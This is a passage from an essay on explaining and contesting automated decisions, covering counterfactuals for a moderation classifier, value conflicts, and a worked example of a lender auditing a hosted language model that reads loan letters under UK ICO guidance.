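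Suppose the platform asks thousands of users to label posts as "harassment" or "not harassment", then trains its classifier on the majority's answers. These users can choose between the two labels, but they can't propose a separate category for insults to officials. An appeal that considers only whether the post fits the existing definition has the same limit. Mushkani calls it "ontological flattening" when a system turns a contested idea into a fixed category that affected people can't challenge.

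In one of Mushkani's cases, a project trained an image generator to design inclusive public spaces. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. The project collected 37,710 comparisons between images and turned them into training preferences by majority vote. People preferred the trained model's images to the original model's more often than the reverse, but many comparisons remained neutral. A neutral answer could mean that the images were equally good, that they showed too little, or that different criteria favoured different images. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected images loses these distinctions. Likewise, a user who thinks it's acceptable to call a councillor a parasite, but not a private citizen, can't express that with a yes or no.

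A platform could allow appeals against the category as well as the individual decision, record dissenting labels, and state what would lead it to revise the category's definition. These measures would give both the author and the councillor a way to change the rule, which an explanation of the rule alone can't do.

The main difficulty is that the conflict may reappear inside the procedure. The platform would have to decide who takes part and how to count their votes. Well-organised groups could dominate, and the councillor may not want to negotiate with people who abuse her. There is also little evidence of how well such a system would work. Mushkani drew on 11 expert interviews and three related case studies for the framework, and offers it as a guide for audits, not a validated measure.

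Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that when governments use algorithms, counterfactuals and transparency both leave people in problematic relationships of dependence, though both are meant to empower them. Pamuk wants explanations that help the public scrutinise power. Those would have to cover the choice of categories and thresholds, because the public can't judge a policy from one person's result.

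### Action or understanding

People may also disagree about what an explanation is for. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* that being able to reverse unfavourable decisions supports two parts of a good life, trust and the ability to plan and act over time. On this view, a useful explanation tells people what to do next. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) reply in *Explanation Hacking* that explanations designed to be feasible and actionable have ethical downsides and can lead to what they call explanation hacking. They argue that explanations should aim at understanding instead.

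The platform could truthfully tell the author of the removed post that it would have stayed up if he had written "disgrace". He could act on this advice immediately, but he wouldn't learn that the rule treats officials like everyone else. Someone determined to abuse the councillor could also use the advice to get past the filter. The councillor herself couldn't use it, because she has no post to rewrite.

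Yet helping someone act can reasonably come before helping her understand. A refused borrower who is about to lose her home may need one workable step more than a full account of the model. A counterfactual also adds to understanding. Sullivan suggests that people understand something better when they can answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and a counterfactual answers one of them. It becomes a problem when a provider leaves out or plays down the main reasons because nobody can act on them. The provider can avoid this by giving the main reasons in order of influence, then offering advice separately.

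Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to change a past one, and justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. They doubt that ordinary counterfactuals are enough to contest a decision. For example, if an error in the data or computation caused the decision, a counterfactual is an inefficient way to find the error. They propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals.

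The author could use his tests to submit the same words about the mayor, or about a councillor from another party. If those posts scored much lower, he would have evidence of unequal treatment and grounds to contest the removal. If they scored the same, his complaint would be about the rule itself. The platform would then have to justify the rule to him, and more tests of the classifier could not do that.

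### Why some explanations are still wrong

Even if values shape explanations this much, some explanations are still better than others. Value pluralism doesn't imply relativism, as the encyclopedia points out, and Berlin also denied that sceptical conclusions followed from it. The values at stake may affect which facts an explanation should include, but they don't change the facts.

Suppose the platform tells the author that it removed his post because of the threat in the second sentence. This explanation would be false, because removing the threat leaves the score above the threshold, while replacing "parasite" brings it below even with the threat still there. The councillor might still welcome the explanation because a threat sounds more serious than an insult, and the author might find it easier to accept.

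Sullivan argues that some explanations can succeed without being faithful to how the system works. For example, Amazon tells shoppers that people who bought one product also bought another. If the aim is to sell more, the best explanation is the one that sells the most, whether or not it is accurate. But when a platform gives a reason for removing a post, it is making a claim about how the decision was made, and that claim can be false even if it persuades every reader.

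A false explanation also makes it harder to argue about values. If the author believes that the threat caused the removal, he will defend the wrong sentence in his appeal. Whoever reviews the appeal may then never consider whether officials should have to tolerate being called parasites.

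## How can explanation be organised when all three constraints apply?

Suppose a lender uses a hosted language model to read applicants' letters, and tests how much one sentence about employment affects the reading. In March, including the sentence raises the share of readings that record a secure job by 70 percentage points, but in June by only 40. The provider may have updated the model, the lender may have changed its test, or the difference may be due to chance.

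### Separating an update from noise

A lender that still has access to the March snapshot can change one thing at a time:

| Test | Model | Method | Effect of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in March | Old | Delete the sentence | 70 points |
| Repeat, in June | Old | Delete the sentence | 68 points |
| New model | New | Delete the sentence | 55 points |
| New model and new method | New | Replace the sentence | 40 points |

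With 1,000 readings of each version of the letter, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the drop from 70 to 68 could easily be due to chance. The update then accounts for about 13 points and the new method for about 15.

The lender can no longer do this once the provider retires the old snapshot. If the March figure came from only 20 readings of each version, its standard error is about 11 points, and the lender can't collect more readings to reduce it. The June result of 55 would then be compatible with no change in the model. The lender therefore has to take enough samples while the old version is still available. Someone who held the weights could repeat the March test at any time.

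### Who can check, and which changes count

A sealed model also leaves the choice of explanation to the lender, because the applicant can't query the model to produce a rival one. An auditor can detect cherry-picking by repeating the lender's stated procedure, but not if an update has made the original snapshot unavailable. Fixing the procedure in advance helps only if the lender also keeps every reply from the model, including those it didn't use. The lender could send the auditor a hash of each day's file of replies, so that she would notice if anyone later deleted some.

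Conflicting values make updates harder to report. Suppose an update changes the decision on 20 of 1,000 stored applications. Fourteen refusals become approvals. Six approvals become refusals, and all six are from the 60 self-employed applicants. The lender's risk manager sees a 2% change that slightly increases lending. A group that represents self-employed people sees one in ten of them lose a loan. The update would trigger notice if the threshold were a 5% change within any occupational group, but not if it were 5% of all decisions.

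No single threshold suits both, but the lender doesn't need one. It can keep a full log for the auditor, notify staff of larger shifts, and notify an applicant whenever her own result or advice changes. The applicant's notice needs no numerical threshold because it depends only on her case.

### A lender that reads letters

In a hypothetical deployment, a lender scores applicants as income minus twice debt, adds five points if the applicant's letter describes secure employment, and approves anyone who scores 20 or more. A language model summarises each letter and ends the summary with "secure", "insecure" or "not stated". The lender's own software then applies the rule.

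One applicant has an income of 32 and a debt of 8, which gives her 16 points. Her letter reads: "I have worked at the hospital since 2017. The hospital renewed my contract in May." The model records "insecure", so the lender refuses her. If the model had recorded "secure", she would have scored 21.

New UK rules on significant decisions made about people without meaningful human involvement took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox describes them in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the rules in March.

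A lender could wrongly conclude from this draft that a model's summary combined with a fixed rule is exempt. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) says that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely to fall under the rules in most cases, and its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that software makes no decision of its own when it only applies a rule that a person has set. But here the model evaluates what the applicant wrote about herself, and that evaluation settles the outcome. The draft treats evaluating personal information as a decision and lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant effect. Designing the rule doesn't count as human involvement either.

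The guidance may still change. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to a government announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's November report on advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. In October, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British lenders, published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). These are meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

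### Before the first decision

The lender starts by choosing a dated snapshot instead of an alias. It records the host, the prompt and the settings, and asks when the provider plans to retire the snapshot. The provider's filters or hidden instructions may change even if the snapshot doesn't, so the lender also needs its own tests.

The lender collects 300 past letters, and two employees label each one by hand. Suppose the model misreads three of them, or 1%. The lender then runs a similar test every week and raises an alarm if there are eight or more errors. If the true error rate is still 1% and errors are independent, about 1% of tests will produce a false alarm. If an update raises the rate to 4%, the test will detect it about nine times in ten. The cheap detection methods described earlier can run every hour between tests, though they may miss a change that affects only letters.

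The lender also has the model read each new letter five times, and passes the letter to an employee if the readings differ. Suppose the model records "secure" for a letter 65% of the time and "insecure" the other 35%. The chance that five readings disagree is 1 − 0.65⁵ − 0.35⁵, or 88%, so an employee will probably see it. But repetition often fails to catch a consistent mistake. If the model misreads a letter 90% of the time, all five readings will be wrong in 59% of cases (0.9⁵), as they are for the hospital worker's letter.

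### The explanation and its record

The lender can explain its own rule exactly, but it has to experiment to explain the model's reading of the letter. It submits the letter 200 times as written and 200 times without the sentence about the renewed contract. The model records "insecure" 180 times with the sentence and 30 times without it, a difference of 75 percentage points.

The refusal letter can then state that the applicant scored 16 and needed 20, that the software classified her job as insecure, mainly because of the sentence about her contract, and that a secure job would have added five points. It should include the summary, so that she can compare it with what she wrote, and explain how to ask for a review. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives a similar list for loans, where an applicant may need to know what data the lender used, what period the data covered, what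 the system decided and which risk factors it identified.

The lender can also tell her in the letter that a debt of 6 would get her approved. This is safer than any advice about employment, because a debt of 6 gives her 32 − 12 = 20 points before the model reads her next letter, and that reading can only add points. The lender controls the rest of the rule, so it can promise to honour the advice for a year without knowing what the provider will do.

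For each explanation, the lender keeps a dated record:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused on 3 March, with a score of 16 |
| Version | Snapshot name, host, and hash of the prompt |
| Settings | Temperature 1; five readings per letter |
| Method | Delete one sentence |
| Baseline | The same letter without that sentence |
| Number of runs | 200 for each version of the letter |
| Result and spread | 75 points; 95% interval of 69 to 81 |
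| Intended reader | The applicant; all replies kept for the auditor |
| Expiry | Advice on debt after one year; advice on wording when the snapshot changes |

This format is a proposal, but parts of it have precedents. Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues designed an identity card for explanation methods in *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021). The card covers, among other properties, how closely a method mimics the model and how far randomness affects the result. They paired it with a questionnaire in which people who need explanations say whether an approximation is acceptable and whether explanations should stay the same when the model changes. They meant the card to help organisations choose a method, and were still testing the questionnaire in interviews. The lender's record applies the same idea to each decision.

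Official guidance supports keeping a record but does not prescribe these fields. The ICO's draft recommends a system that produces an audit trail of the key decision points. The checklist in *Task 3* of the ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions includes a record of each model update, how the version changed and how this affects outputs.

### After an update

In June, the provider announces that it will retire the snapshot in four weeks. The lender runs its labelled letters through the replacement. It also resubmits the letters of 500 refused applicants whose advice hasn't expired. The new version produces different results for 15 of these letters, and nine of the applicants, including the hospital worker, would now be approved.

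The lender leaves the March record as it is, because it still describes what happened in March. It marks the advice on wording as expired and sends the nine applicants a new notice. The notice tells the hospital worker that a newer version read her job as secure, which would have given her a score of 21, and that she can ask for a review. The lender shouldn't approve all nine automatically, because the new readings may be wrong. An employee has to compare them with the letters.

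### The appeal

The hospital worker asks for a review on 10 June and sends her contract, which has no end date. Under UK law, the lender must respond within one month, though it can take up to two more months if her request is complex. The ICO's draft recommends a trained reviewer with the authority to change the decision and access to the original facts, which here means the letter itself as well as the model's summary.

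The reviewer reads the letter and the contract, changes "insecure" to "secure", and applies the same rule. The applicant scores 21 and gets her loan. The reviewer could correct the mistake without knowing why the model had made it. If the applicant had objected to the rule itself, for example because it favours permanent employees, correcting the summary would not have helped. The lender needs a separate way to bring such complaints to the people who set the rule.

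Reversals can also reveal faults in the system, and the ICO recommends monitoring them. Suppose reviewers reverse 12 of 40 refusals that depended on a letter, but only one of 40 that depended on debt alone. The lender should then suspect that the system is misreading letters. People who appeal are not a random sample, so the lender should also check some letters from people who didn't appeal.

A right to human review can have little effect in practice. The nearest documented practice comes from hiring. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* summarises the regulator's work with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many described their tools as decision support, but the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence of inconsistent practice. The lender should therefore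 check that its reviewers have enough time to read the letters and that they sometimes change decisions.

The steps differ in how well evidence supports them and in how much they depend on the provider:

| Step | What supports it | What the provider must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the version | Some providers document fixed versions | Selection of a snapshot |
| Test for changes | Published experiments, including trials on commercial APIs | Testing under the contract |
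| Delete sentences and repeat readings | Published experiments on open and commercial models | Enough queries |
| Keep a dated record | Guidance on audit trails; the fields are a proposal | A reliable version name |
| Reissue after an update | A proposal | A period when both versions are available |
| Appeal to a person | A legal duty in the UK; weak practice in hiring | Nothing |

The lender can start with the appeal and the record even if its provider refuses to cooperate. A record without a reliable version name is weaker, but it still preserves the letter, the summary and the date.

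### Replacing the sealed model

The lender could avoid much of this work by using an interpretable model. Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for one. The usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate, but Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, cite Rudin's reply that in practice they need not be. They add that most research considers only predictive performance, so researchers who build interpretable models are always catching up.

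The ICO's guidance leans towards Rudin's position. It advises organisations that process social or demographic data to prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes, and says that justification standards for credit largely require fully transparent systems. It also reports that some banks and insurers use opaque "challenger" models for comparison while keeping interpretable models in customer-facing tools.

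Neither source measures how much accuracy a lender loses by using an interpretable model, and the benchmark results for the interpretable language model described earlier are weak evidence about credit. A lender can measure the difference on its own data by running a challenger model in parallel. If the challenger predicts repayment correctly for 890 of 1,000 past loans and the interpretable rule does so for 880, the rule is one percentage point less accurate. The comparison includes only people who got loans, so it can't show how accurate either model would be for applicants the lender refused.

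In the hospital worker's case, a form would work in place of the language model. The lender could ask when she started her job and whether her contract has an end date, then apply the rule directly to her answers. Nobody would have to explain how a model interpreted her letter.

A form records only what its designer thought to ask, so an applicant who missed two payments because her husband had died may find nowhere to say so. Madsen and colleagues raise the broader difficulty that many companies lack the expertise to build interpretable models that perform well. They also warn that a model sold as interpretable may have only one interpretable part. A lender that buys such a model should find out which part is interpretable.

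### A transparent layer for decisions

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that Rudin's choice is no longer open because language models are already so widespread in institutions and a decision tree can't replace them. Leonelli proposes a "glassbox" that uses the language model only to extract facts and a Bayesian network to make the decision. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as employment and income, with probabilities for how each depends on the others. Experts specify the network before any applications arrive.

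Leonelli illustrates the design with an application for state benefits. The language model processes the file and classifies the applicant as unemployed with high confidence, but it also finds weak signs of regular income. The network flags this combination as unlikely. The language model then rechecks only the evidence of income, such as bank statements, and finds that the applicant receives none. The network calculates a probability of 0.87 that the applicant is eligible and saves each step. An applicant who disagrees can challenge a particular entry, such as her record of contributions.

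The network treats each of the language model's readings as uncertain evidence that shifts a probability. Suppose the hospital worker's income and account history suggest an 80% chance that her job is secure, or odds of 4 to 1. If the model records "insecure" three times as often for insecure jobs as for secure ones, that reading lowers the odds to 4 to 3, or a probability of 57%. The mistake would do less damage than it did under the lender's rule.

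But the same arithmetic can count against someone the model reads correctly. If only 20% of people with her income and history have secure jobs, an equally reliable reading of "secure" raises the odds from 1/4 to 3/4, a probability of 43%. The network would still classify her job as probably insecure, although her letter was clear and the model read it correctly. The ICO's draft warns about this kind of reasoning because what is true of much of a population may not be true of an individual.

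Leonelli has not built the system and gives no accuracy figures, so the probabilities in the benefits example are only illustrations. The paper acknowledges that the system's weakest point is the language model. If it consistently misses a certain kind of statement, a sound network will produce wrong results, and nothing in the network's structure will reveal the error. A badly specified network is also dangerous, because its orderly record may give a wrong decision more authority.

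The design handles conflicts of value better than it handles updates. It records whether a renewed contract counts as secure employment as an explicit entry that people can dispute, and any revision needs authorisation. But that procedure governs only the network, and the provider can still update the language model that feeds it, so the lender would need the same version controls and change tests.

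The lender's arrangement already has the main advantage of the glassbox, since a transparent rule makes the decision. The lender could add the consistency check with little extra work, for example by sending an application to an employee if the model records "unemployed" while the bank statements show a monthly salary.

### Relying on validated performance

Another alternative is to focus more on whether the system works and less on why. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue that regulators should put more weight on validation, which means checking that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They classify systems by validity and explainability. A validated medical diagnostic tool can deserve trust even if nobody can explain its results, while an explainable system that hasn't been properly tested is unsuitable for high-stakes use.

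The argument applies to interpretable models too. A rule such as "income minus twice debt" is easy to understand but may still predict repayment poorly. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel propose testing before and after deployment, independent evaluators, and liability for harm. They present no measurements of their own to show that validation protects people better than explanation does, and they accept that validation must not become an excuse for opacity.

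Average accuracy doesn't show whether the system was right about a particular applicant. A model that misreads 1% of letters will misread 100 of every 10,000, and the people affected need a way to find out. Validation can also miss faults that nobody thought to test for. Madsen and colleagues mention a hospital that needed people to enter patient data on a computer but accepted only candidates with programming experience. Another employer rejected applicants for a clerk's job if they didn't mention floor-buffing. A test for bias by sex or race might have found nothing wrong, but an explanation that listed "no floor-buffing" as a reason would have looked odd immediately.

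Updates also weaken validation. If a provider changes its model every month and a full validation takes six weeks, the lender will always rely on results for an earlier version. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel leave the limits of validation in dynamic systems to future research.

Validating a model is more useful when it reads letters than when it predicts repayment. An employee can check a summary against its letter the same day, whereas it may take years to learn whether a borrower repays. This favours using a validated language model to extract facts and an interpretable rule to make the decision.

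### When to decline a sealed model

The ICO's guidance allows a black box only if the organisation has considered its risks, has the capacity to use it responsibly, and can supplement it with tools that give people meaningful reasons. It advises organisations that buy a system to put the same questions to the vendor. For a model that is sealed and may change, these requirements can be made more specific. A deployer should decline to use one for significant decisions about people unless it can meet all four of these conditions:

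1. **A simpler system would do clearly worse.** The deployer has compared the sealed model with an interpretable model, or with a form, on its own cases.
2. **People can check the model's contribution against other evidence.** Otherwise, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can find a mistake.
3. **The deployer can detect a harmful change and correct its effects.** It needs a fixed version or frequent tests, and enough staff to revisit the decisions made in between.
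4. **Someone can alter the decision in time.** A review that ends after a family has lost its home comes too late.

The third condition is partly a matter of arithmetic. The expected number of extra errors before the next test is

letters per day × days between tests × rise in the error rate.

With 200 letters a day, weekly tests and a rise from 1% to 4%, that is 200 × 7 × 0.03 = 42 letters. The lender doesn't know which letters these are, so it might have to reread all 1,400. But a letter affects the decision only if the applicant scores at least 15 and less than 20 without it. If these applicants make up a fifth of the total, staff have 280 letters to reread. A lender that can't reread them should test more often or not use the model.

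The letter reader can meet all four conditions if it uses a fixed snapshot and the letters contain useful information that a form would not capture. A sealed model that returns only a credit score does not meet the second. A reviewer can check the input data but has nothing to compare the score with, and an explanation from the same vendor is not independent evidence. The bank would need the vendor to disclose the factors and how they contributed to the score, or to let an auditor test the model and examine disputed cases. If the vendor refuses, the bank should use a model it can inspect.

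If the sealed model really is more accurate, declining to use it means that the simpler rule will refuse some people who would have repaid. The bank can refuse fewer of them by letting the sealed model recommend approvals that the rule would miss, and having an employee decide every case that neither would approve. The employee would need the time and authority to disagree with both. Some applicants would still get a loan because of a score that nobody can explain, which those who were refused might reasonably consider unfair.
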